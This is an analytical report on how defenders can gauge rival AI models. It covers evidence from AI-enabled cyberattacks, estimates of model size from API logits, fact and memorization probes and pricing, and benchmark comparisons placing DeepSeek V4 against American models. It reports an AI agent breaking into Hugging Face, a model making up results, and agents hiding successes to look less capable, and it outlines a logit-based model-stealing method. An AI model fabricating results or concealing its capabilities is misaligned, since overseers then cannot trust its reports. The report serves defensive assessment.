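A defender can use a catalogue like this to judge which abilities would matter most, and so which to test first. It doesn't show how good a particular model is at any of them, because a request shows what the attacker wanted but not whether the answer was useful. Rodriguez and colleagues had to measure that separately, and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from the period, solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. It succeeded on 40% of those about avoiding detection but only about 6% of those about exploiting software flaws. The requests also date from a time when models were much weaker, so they are weak evidence of what attackers would ask of a current one.

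In a newer analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic sorted a year of AI-enabled attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard database of attackers' techniques. They question the common assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques is a good measure of the risk it poses. A model can give a beginner a wide range of techniques, so a long list in an attack log may reflect the tool more than the person using it. Nor does the list necessarily show much about how well either would do against a hard target.

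### Attacks that nobody records

A defender might try to estimate an agent's success rate by collecting known attacks and counting the break-ins. The result depends on how attacks become known. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $d_s$ the share of successful attacks that somebody detects and records, and $d_f$ the same share for failed ones. The apparent success rate $\hat{p}$ then follows from

$$\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{d_s}{d_f}$$

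Suppose an agent attacks 1,000 organisations and breaks into 100 of them, a true success rate of 10%. Victims often notice a theft eventually, but few people report a failed attempt. A defender who relies on blocked attempts in security logs has the opposite problem, because a successful intruder may never set off an alarm. With invented but plausible detection rates, the two kinds of evidence give very different answers:

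| Source of evidence | Successes recorded | Failures recorded | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of breaches | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 57% |
| Logs of blocked attacks | 10 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 2% |

An estimate based only on detected attacks overstates the success rate when successes are easier to detect than failures, and understates it when they are harder to detect. Success rates estimated from published incidents are probably too high because successes are easier to detect. But an agent that gets better at hiding its successes lowers $d_s$, the probability that a success is detected, so it can look less capable as it improves.

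This problem affects provider logs less because they include failures. If Anthropic's "handful" of break-ins means four or five out of 30 targets, the group succeeded about 15% of the time. But Anthropic may not have been able to confirm every success. Unit 42's evidence had a similar gap because the hacker had attacked an unknown number of machines on a list that he deleted before the investigators arrived.

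An estimate of an agent's ability also depends on what we count. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agent's actions in the Hugging Face attack failed. Its success rate per action makes it look clumsy, but it still got in. If Hugging Face had stopped it early, the company would have had a log full of failures and little sign of what the agent could do with another day.

### What a success is evidence of

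A defender learns more from a break-in if the target was hard to breach. Both the agent in the Unit 42 case and the hacker attacked systems whose owners hadn't patched known flaws, for which public attack code often exists. Success against such a target shows that an agent can find a vulnerable system and follow known steps. By contrast, OpenAI says that its models used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to run code on Hugging Face's servers. Careless owners can't explain that success, so a defender should treat it as much stronger evidence of ability.

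A person can also help an AI agent before the attack starts. The hacker in the Unit 42 case had written some of the agent's tools, including instructions for searching the internet for targets. Unit 42 recovered no orders after the first one in the session it studied, but missing records don't prove that he gave no others. Help from an AI can also go unrecorded. The hacker had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the directories where he developed his attacks, and had turned off storage of its responses. So the break-ins that Unit 42 classes as manual may also have involved a model, and a different one from DeepSeek's.

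Attackers don't necessarily use the best model available to them. This hacker also tried Western models, but OpenAI's safeguards blocked some of his requests, and the company disabled an account that it believes was his. Unit 42 thinks he settled on DeepSeek because it was the most permissive. A better-funded attacker may have a stronger model but use a weaker one for routine targets, since every attack gives defenders a chance to study the model used. Evidence from past attacks therefore tends to show what attackers find convenient, and a defender who takes it as the limit of their ability will underprepare.

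Most of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Unit 42's report promotes Palo Alto Networks' products, including a service for defending against AI attacks, and Anthropic argues in its report that defenders need models like Claude. Unit 42 also says the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes, but the work it describes was mostly sampling about 100 addresses and checking software versions on roughly 40 of them. A person with a short script wouldn't need hundreds of hours to do that.

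The companies' commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to findings that don't help them sell their products, such as Unit 42's statement that the autonomous attacks compromised nobody and Anthropic's admission that its model made up results. It doesn't make the reports false.

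## Estimating size, architecture and training compute from outside

Attack logs contain almost no information about a model's size, so a defender who wants to estimate it has to query the model or study how its provider sells it. Researchers can measure one dimension of a model's architecture exactly, but they can only estimate everything else, usually with errors of a factor of two or more.

### Reading a model's width from its outputs

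A language model produces its logits in two steps. It first turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, whose length $h$ is the model's width. Its last layer then multiplies the hidden vector $g$ by a fixed matrix $W$, which gives one logit for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z = W g$$

A language model's vocabulary is much larger than its width. Meta's early LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this difference to work out the width from the logits alone.

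Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and a defender sends it three prompts. Each column of $Q$ below holds the four logits for one prompt, and each column of $H$ holds the hidden vector behind them:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&1&5\\1&2&5\\4&3&10\\5&0&5\end{pmatrix}}_{Q}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{W}\;\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&1&5\\1&2&5\end{pmatrix}}_{H}$$

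The defender sees only $Q$, but can notice that its third column equals the first plus twice the second. Further prompts would also give linear combinations of the first two columns, so the width must be 2. The rank of $Q$ is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a linear combination of the others. The rank can never exceed $h$ and normally reaches $h$ once the defender has sent at least $h$ varied prompts.

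Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the singular values of $Q$, which measure how much the logits vary in each independent direction, and looked for the point where these values drop sharply. With slightly more than 2,048 prompts to Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, they found the drop at 2,047. Their estimate was within one of the true width for five of the six open models they tried. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal width of 768. They estimated 757 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

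Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned complete logits. But OpenAI's API listed the probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers raise or lower the logits of tokens they chose, so the team could bring other tokens into the list and correct for the adjustment. For less than $20, they recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $200, and they estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI approved the work and helped confirm the results. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive, so a defender can't count on using it against a current commercial model.

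Even an exact width gives only a rough parameter count. A dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token, has about $12Lh^2$ parameters, where $L$ is the number of layers and $h$ is the width. With a width of 2,048, that comes to 1.2 billion parameters for 24 layers and 2.4 billion for 48. The width is even less informative for a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its parameters into blocks called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. Its developer can add experts, and therefore parameters, without changing the width.

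### Why the method stops at the last layer

Extending the method to deeper layers would let a defender learn the rest of the architecture, but Khilar (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that a cleverer algorithm wouldn't make this possible, because different networks can produce exactly the same outputs.

Even in the last layer, a defender can recover $W$ only up to an unknown rotation, because rotating every hidden vector and applying the opposite rotation to $W$ leaves all the logits unchanged. The rotation doesn't affect the width.

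The ambiguity is much greater in the layer below the last. Khilar built a toy model with a width of 64 whose inputs varied in only 8 independent directions. This layer contained a 32 by 64 matrix, which has 2,048 parameters. Changing how the matrix treats the 56 unused directions has no effect on any output, so 32 × 56 = 1,792 of the parameters, or 87.5%, cannot be determined from outside. Khilar also added two neurons whose effects cancel out, which increased the layer from 32 neurons to 34 but left the outputs the same to within rounding error.

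The 87.5% figure depends on the choice of 8 directions, and a large model's inputs are far more varied. Khilar leaves open how much of a realistic network is impossible to recover. The cancelling neurons are a more general problem, since anyone could add such a pair to a layer of this kind. An observer can therefore infer, at best, the smallest network that would produce the outputs.

A provider might try to hide the last layer by adding random noise to the logits. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise, but the recovered width was still correct, at exactly 64, even when the noise was about as large as the logits.

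### Counting obscure facts

A defender who sees only text can estimate a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall. Li's obscure factual questions were mainly designed for this, though they also help to identify related models. A model can work out the answer to a sum, but it has to store the year a little-known museum opened. Picking one year out of about 500 plausible ones takes 9 bits (2⁹ = 512), and earlier experiments suggest that a network can store about 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter. Storing more such facts therefore takes more parameters.

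Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. An easy one asks for the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest asks which country contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill (Canada). To set the levels, Li checked which of six reference models of increasing size could answer each question. After dropping 89 questions that were ambiguous or wrong, Li plotted the scores of 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line:

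$$A = 0.242 + 0.159\,\log_{10} N$$

Here $A$ is the share of correct answers, averaged over the seven levels, and $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 15.9 percentage points. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.910$). To estimate the size of a closed model, a defender solves for $N$. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so

$$N = 10^{(0.826-0.242)/0.159} \approx 10^{3.67} \approx 4{,}700$$

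which is 4.7 trillion parameters. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction, from 1.5 to 15 trillion.

Li checked the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three. Some were much worse, putting Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at 490 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at 18 billion. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is also less certain than its interval suggests, because the sample has hardly any models above a trillion parameters and Li had to extrapolate well beyond them.

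For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active per token ($R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41). This makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to running costs, which depend more on the active parameters.

### When refusals make a model look small

The method gives strange results for Anthropic's Claude Opus models. These are Li's figures for the versions without extended reasoning:

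| Model | Score | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 892 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 538 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion |

Taken literally, the estimates imply that Anthropic shrank its model by more than four fifths in two releases. Li attributes the drop to the later versions' far more frequent refusals, which score zero, just as wrong answers do. Something similar happened earlier with Sonnet, when the refusal rate at the fifth level of obscurity rose from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 85% for Sonnet 4. The overall score fell from 72.6% to 51.1%, which on Li's line would make Sonnet 4 about 22 times smaller than 3.7 Sonnet.

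A defender could try to correct for this by deducting points for wrong answers, which favours models that decline to answer over those that guess. With a two-point deduction for each wrong answer, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion, while the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses when it can't answer correctly, falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion. This reverses the order of the two models, and the scores don't show which order is right, because a model may decline a question whether or not it could have answered correctly.

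If a model refuses many questions, the size estimate is best treated as a minimum. A developer could make a large model seem smaller by training it to answer "I don't know" to obscure questions, and few customers would miss the answers. A developer could also make a model seem larger than it is by letting it look facts up without telling the user. Li doubts that any of the tested services did this, because even the best models answered only about 28% of the hardest questions.

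### How much the scoring rules matter

The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the code and found two serious problems. First, that version deducted points for wrong answers, but its code raised any negative score at a given level to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This helped small models, which often guess wrong, and flattened the line relating score to size, so the same lead in score corresponded to a larger difference in size. Second, they flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. After they fixed both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion.

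Sturb and LawrenceC take the change as evidence that such estimates depend too much on the details of the method, and don't claim that 1.5 trillion is right. Li largely agreed in a reply to their post, and said that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days. Li concluded that "no single point estimate is honest", because the estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion depending on the penalty, whether the floor at zero was kept, and whether the analysis used all open models or only mixture-of-experts ones.

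The revised paper removes the penalty, so scores can't go negative and the floor no longer matters. But a defender should still treat the factor of 3.2 as too narrow, because it only describes how open models scatter around one line under one scoring rule. It doesn't account for the choice of rule, which changed the GPT-5.5 estimate more than fivefold, or for any systematic difference between open and closed models.

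### Predicting the next word of famous books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) also estimates size from what a model has memorized, but uses texts so famous that almost every model will have seen them many times. The defender gives the model a fragment of a book such as *Alice in Wonderland* and checks whether it predicts the next word, which larger models tend to do more accurately. Results from a single book are noisy, so Nikolić repeats the test with many texts and fragment lengths. Some of the measurements also subtract the model's accuracy on obscure texts, to separate memorization from general skill at prediction.

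This gives hundreds of numbers for each model. A standard technique called principal component analysis combines them into a single index $z$, chosen so that the models differ along it as much as possible. Nikolić then fits a curve to models of known size:

$$\hat{N} = a\,e^{bz}$$

Equal increases in the index multiply the estimated size by the same factor. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.95 on 19 dense open models.

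A second test compares two models directly. The larger one should predict better on most of the texts. But a model trained on many copies of one book will do well on fragments of every length from that book, so the test treats all the results from one book as a block instead of counting them as dozens of independent pieces of evidence. The test identified the larger model with precision and recall of around 90%. The final figure is the higher of the two methods' results, and Nikolić presents it as a lower bound on the model's size.

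The approach rests on the assumptions that famous texts are about equally common in every developer's training data and that a model's size affects its accuracy on these texts more than anything else, including the length of training. Nikolić also assumes that the developer isn't trying to hide the model's size.

The lower bounds were correct for all 16 mixture-of-experts models in the study. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because a lower bound can be correct and still much too low, as "at least 10 billion parameters" would be for a model with a trillion. For 21 closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, the bounds put the models in roughly the same order as the companies' own product ranges. Some developers' bounds rose sharply from one generation to the next, while others stayed below what looks like a fixed ceiling.

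A defender could use both memory tests, but a change in how developers train models could skew both, so agreement between them would be only modest reassurance. One reader of Sturb and LawrenceC's post expects fact-based estimates to become too low, because developers have little commercial reason to teach their models obscure facts. Estimates based on famous books should be less affected.

### Price and speed

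The older way of estimating size is to work backwards from what a service charges and how fast it runs. To produce a token, the hardware has to read every active parameter from memory. This gives a rough formula:

$$N_{\text{active}} \approx \frac{\text{memory bandwidth} \times \text{utilisation}}{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{bytes per parameter}}$$

If a server can read 20 terabytes per second and sends a customer 100 tokens per second, it can read at most 200 gigabytes per token. At one byte per parameter, the model has at most 200 billion active parameters. That limit falls to 80 billion if the server achieves only 40% of its rated bandwidth, then rises to 160 billion if the provider has also compressed the weights to half a byte each. Some servers predict several tokens ahead and check them in one pass, which raises the token rate and makes the model look smaller than it is.

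Prices are even harder to interpret. A server can read the weights once and use them for many customers at the same time, so the cost of each token depends on how busy the service is. The provider then adds a profit margin that outsiders don't know. Li puts the error in estimates based on price and speed at more than a factor of two.

These estimates measure active parameters, while accuracy on factual questions reflects something closer to the total. A defender who has both could in principle estimate what fraction of the model is active for each token, but the errors would compound. If one estimate could be off by a factor of two and the other by a factor of three, their ratio could be off by a factor of six.

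### Checking estimates against disclosures

Developers rarely publish the figures needed to check outside estimates of their models. Anthropic partly did so on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026).

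One of those who had to revise an estimate was Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of AI hardware. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov set out how the disclosure changed an earlier guess about the Claude Opus 4 series. The last row below follows from the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
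| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Share of hardware capacity used when serving customers | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The two guesses differ by a factor of four in training compute but fit roughly the same prices, because a smaller model on less efficient servers can cost as much to run as a larger one on better servers. Nesov had no way to choose between the guesses without Anthropic's disclosure.

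Nesov also assumes that these models have about eight times as many parameters in total as they use for each token, so the revised guess implies a total of about 3.6 trillion. Li's central estimate for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning is 1.6 trillion, with an interval from 0.5 to 5.1 trillion. The two are compatible, but most guesses would be compatible with an interval that wide.

The disclosure is a limited test. Anthropic gave a ceiling for most of its 2026 models, not a figure for each, and Nesov points out that the largest ones may have used more. The ceiling is on compute, so it doesn't directly test estimates of parameter counts. Outsiders also have to trust the company's statement. A developer might want to appear to be under 10²⁶ operations, where some regulation begins. But according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has been asking since June for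 a threshold of 10²⁵, which it expects would cover more of its own models.

If outsiders make the same mistake about an adversary's model, they will underestimate how many organisations could have built it. backslashN raises this concern about proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If training a leading model takes less compute than the negotiators assumed, a cluster too small to attract attention may be enough.

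### Why size says little about ability

Developers now train models in two main stages. The model first learns to predict text (pretraining), then attempts tasks while the developer's software rewards successful attempts (reinforcement learning). More parameters and pretraining compute mainly improve text prediction, which developers measure by pretraining loss (lower is better). Kaplan notes that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

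oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on an index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3, which are reasoning models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, scored higher on the index. A defender who had somehow learned the loss of GPT-4o and o1 would have thought them equally capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. (Each company measures loss with its own code, so the figures are comparable only within a company.)

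The wider trend fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and leading developers turned more to reinforcement learning. The timing alone doesn't prove that these changes caused the speedup, since other methods were improving too.

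Models have also become more capable for their size. Li found that open models of a given size gained about two percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Their knowledge of obscure facts hardly changed, which Sturb and LawrenceC confirmed in every version of the analysis they tried. A defender who doesn't know when a model was made therefore can't reliably infer its size from its score on a reasoning test, or its reasoning ability from its size. For example, Li's central estimate of GPT-5.4's size is about half that for GPT-4.1, an older and less capable model, although the intervals overlap.

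Training compute has the same weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in a year with about 1.7 × 10²⁵. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for a much faster decline in the compute needed to match a capability level that an earlier model has already reached.

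A critic of that estimate objects that it depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many researchers believe that the developers of both models used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, later models could match them with less compute partly because the originals were wasteful. The critic accepts that later models did catch up, but thinks this should be kept separate from progress in the most efficient methods.

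A defender's estimate of how long a shortage of compute will hold a rival back depends on which of these rates the defender uses. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's current model in about 15 months at the slower rate and about 7 months at the faster one.

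## Measuring ability with tests and placing it on a common scale

Because size is a poor guide to ability, a defender who can query or download a model has to test it. Raw test scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the test's difficulty as well as the model's ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 97% on a mathematics test and 44% on a programming test. Those two scores don't show whether it is better at mathematics than at programming, or how it compares with its rivals.

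CAISI (2026) gave the model nine tests in five fields and compared it with American models:

| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
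| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CTF-Archive is a set of 285 hacking puzzles. In SWE-Bench, a model has to fix reported bugs in real software, and in PortBench, it has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. From these results and older ones, CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's published results as showing a gap of only about two months.

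### Item response theory

CAISI's method comes from the testing of people, where examiners often have to compare students who sat different papers. Item response theory treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is a logistic function of the difference:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

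A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher and to 88% if it is two units higher.

The evaluator can't observe abilities or difficulties directly, so it records which models solved which tasks, and software searches for the abilities and difficulties that make this record most probable. The models don't all have to take the same tests. Suppose the tasks within each test are about equally hard, and model A solves three quarters of an old test while model B solves half. A's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 3 and B's are 1, which puts A ahead by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 units. On a newer, harder test, A solves a quarter of the tasks and model C solves half, so C is 1.1 units ahead of A. C must then be about 2.2 units ahead of B, although B and C never took the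 same test. This is how CAISI could place 35 models on one scale using 16 benchmarks, of which DeepSeek V4 took nine.

The chain from B to C only works if the gap between two models is the same on every task. More elaborate versions of the theory relax this assumption by giving each task a second number for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. CAISI chose the one-parameter version, or Rasch model, because it is the simplest and predicts results well. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) offers some independent support for that choice. It hid a fifth of the answers in a large set of test results, compared how well several versions predicted them, and also settled on the Rasch model.

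### Working through the scores

CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, on which an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. These are its estimates with their 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4, so the ratio of their odds is

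$$3^{460/200} = 3^{2.3} \approx 12.5$$

On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, its odds are 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5, which is a success rate of 12.5/13.5, or about 93%. (CAISI's later reports describe the scale as a tenfold increase per 400 points. That would make the ratio about 14, but the success rate would still round to 93%.)

The same gap in ability produces a much larger difference in success rates on hard tasks than on easy ones. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58% of the time, a difference of 48 percentage points. The difference shrinks to 9 points on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves 90% of the time, which GPT-5.5 should solve 99% of the time. The three mathematics tests provide little information about these models because all the models score above 90% on them.

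If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on their difference is $\sqrt{28^2+28^2} \approx 40$ points. GPT-5.5 is then 420 to 500 points ahead of DeepSeek V4, and its odds of solving a given task are 10 to 16 times as high. On tasks that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has a 91% to 94% chance. DeepSeek V4 leads GPT-5.4 mini by 51 points with a margin of error of 54, so we can't tell from this test which of the two is better.

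These margins are probably too narrow, since they take the statistical model and the choice of tests as given. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated test results under 18,000 sets of conditions and found that some widely used fitting methods give unreliable rankings when there are few models or when the models' abilities are not normally distributed. CAISI had only 35 models, many from the same few companies, whereas a school exam may have thousands of test-takers. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) also found substantial measurement noise in leaderboard scores, using results from more than 4,000 models.

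The weights also affect the result. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. CAISI doesn't average the raw percentages, but if we do, GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 by 20 percentage points when each field counts equally and by 14 when each test does. Neither weighting is wrong, but a defender should choose one according to which abilities would do the most harm.

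### From a score to a number of months

CAISI expresses a gap in months by plotting each model's score against its release date and finding when American models reached the Chinese model's score. DeepSeek V4 performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released about eight months earlier, in August 2025.

CAISI also draws a trend line for each country, using only models that beat every earlier model from the same country. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the lines begin with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. A trend line smooths out the uneven timing of releases, but it can hide a recent change in the pace of progress.

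The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, provides an independent check. It combines many benchmarks in a similar way, but uses each AI model's overall score on a benchmark rather than its results on individual tasks, and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The scale assigns GPT-5 a score of exactly 150. DeepSeek V4 gets 149.2, with a 90% interval from 147.5 to 151.2, and GPT-5.5 gets 158.7. So Epoch also places DeepSeek V4 close to GPT-5, without access to CAISI's private PortBench.

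The frontier on Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, or 1.2 a month, so DeepSeek V4's interval of roughly two points either way equals more than a month and a half of progress either way. CAISI's interval looks tighter. If GPT-5 would score about 800 on CAISI's scale, the American frontier rose by about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and an error of 28 points is only about half a month of progress. Part of the difference may arise because Epoch resamples whole benchmark results, so its interval includes some of the uncertainty that comes from which tests it happens to have.

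The definition of the lag between open-weight and leading models can matter more than the error in their scores. Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model on a given day and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. By this rule, open models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. If the rule instead requires the open model's central estimate to be higher than the leader's, the average lag is six months.

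The two rules give very different lags for DeepSeek V4 from the same scores. The lag is about five months under the looser rule, because DeepSeek V4 is not significantly worse than GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.3 and was the leading model until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Under the stricter rule, DeepSeek V4 fell behind when GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, so the lag is more than eight and a half months.

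All of these measures are backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes them from a forward-looking gap, the time until the follower reaches what the leader can do now. A defender preparing for today's best capabilities to spread needs the forward-looking gap, which can be much longer if the leader is improving faster than the follower. For Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, scaling01 estimated a backward-looking gap of about five months. But scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 11 months after its release, with a 90% range of roughly 9 to 14 months. That range leaves out uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score, which scaling01 had to convert from Anthropic's own version of the index.

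Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported in April that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%. A percentage can't be compared with a number of months without knowing how quickly scores on the same measure are rising, so a 2.7% lead isn't necessarily smaller than a lead of several months.

### Why DeepSeek's own results looked better

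DeepSeek's technical report shows V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. DeepSeek could have gotten this result without misreporting anything. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, partly to check that it was running the model correctly. DeepSeek and CAISI disagree because they counted different tests.

DeepSeek V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 39 percentage points on CTF-Archive, 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2, but by at most 7 on each of CAISI's other six tests. DeepSeek's report featured none of the three tests with large gaps, and developers have an obvious reason to leave out bad results.

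Contamination could widen the difference. A test is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data, so the model may remember answers instead of working them out. A developer can also train on tasks that resemble a well-known test, which raises the score on that test more than the underlying skill. PortBench should be safe from direct contamination because CAISI has never published it. The ARC-AGI-2 questions are "semi-private", meaning that a few outside organisations may have seen them.

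The two software tests fit this explanation. GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 1.5 times DeepSeek V4's on SWE-Bench, which is public, and about 4.5 times on PortBench. These figures are rough because PortBench awards partial credit. Comparing odds largely removes the effect of one test being easier, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the wider gap on PortBench by itself. GLM-5.2 shows a similar pattern. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured its PortBench score at 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

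But contamination can't be the whole explanation. CTF-Archive, the test on which DeepSeek V4 fell furthest behind, is also public, according to CAISI's report on GLM-5.2. The three difficult tests may require skills that DeepSeek V4 lacks, such as keeping a long task on course. At least one Chinese model has also done well on an unfamiliar test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 a fully private set of office tasks, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored higher.

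### Objections to CAISI's evaluation

Critics objected that CAISI, an American government agency, had found American models ahead on tests that outsiders can't run. They also questioned its choice of benchmarks and how it compared costs. Keeping PortBench secret protects it from contamination, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether CAISI made a mistake, such as a bug that affects one model more than another.

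CAISI answers that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. This rules out the simplest kind of bias, running many tests and reporting only those the rival failed. But an agency could still commit in advance to fields where it expected its own country's models to lead. Hacking and software are reasonable things for a security agency to test, but a Chinese agency with different worries could reasonably have picked other fields.

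Epoch's result is the best evidence that CAISI's estimate doesn't depend on its private tests. The British government's AI Security Institute, AISI, has also tested DeepSeek V4, though only on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short tasks, on which DeepSeek V4 matched a closed model from five months earlier. DeepSeek V4 did worse on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, where it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't among the best at hacking even when new.

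| Evidence on DeepSeek V4 | Distance behind the frontier |
|---|---|
| Tests that DeepSeek published | About 2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| Epoch's index, lenient rule | About 5 months |
| CAISI's five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch's index, strict rule | More than 8½ months |
| AISI's simulated network | More than 7 months |

The independent estimates vary a good deal, but none is close to two months. A defender could reasonably use a range of five to nine months and look at the separate fields before relying on any single figure in that range.

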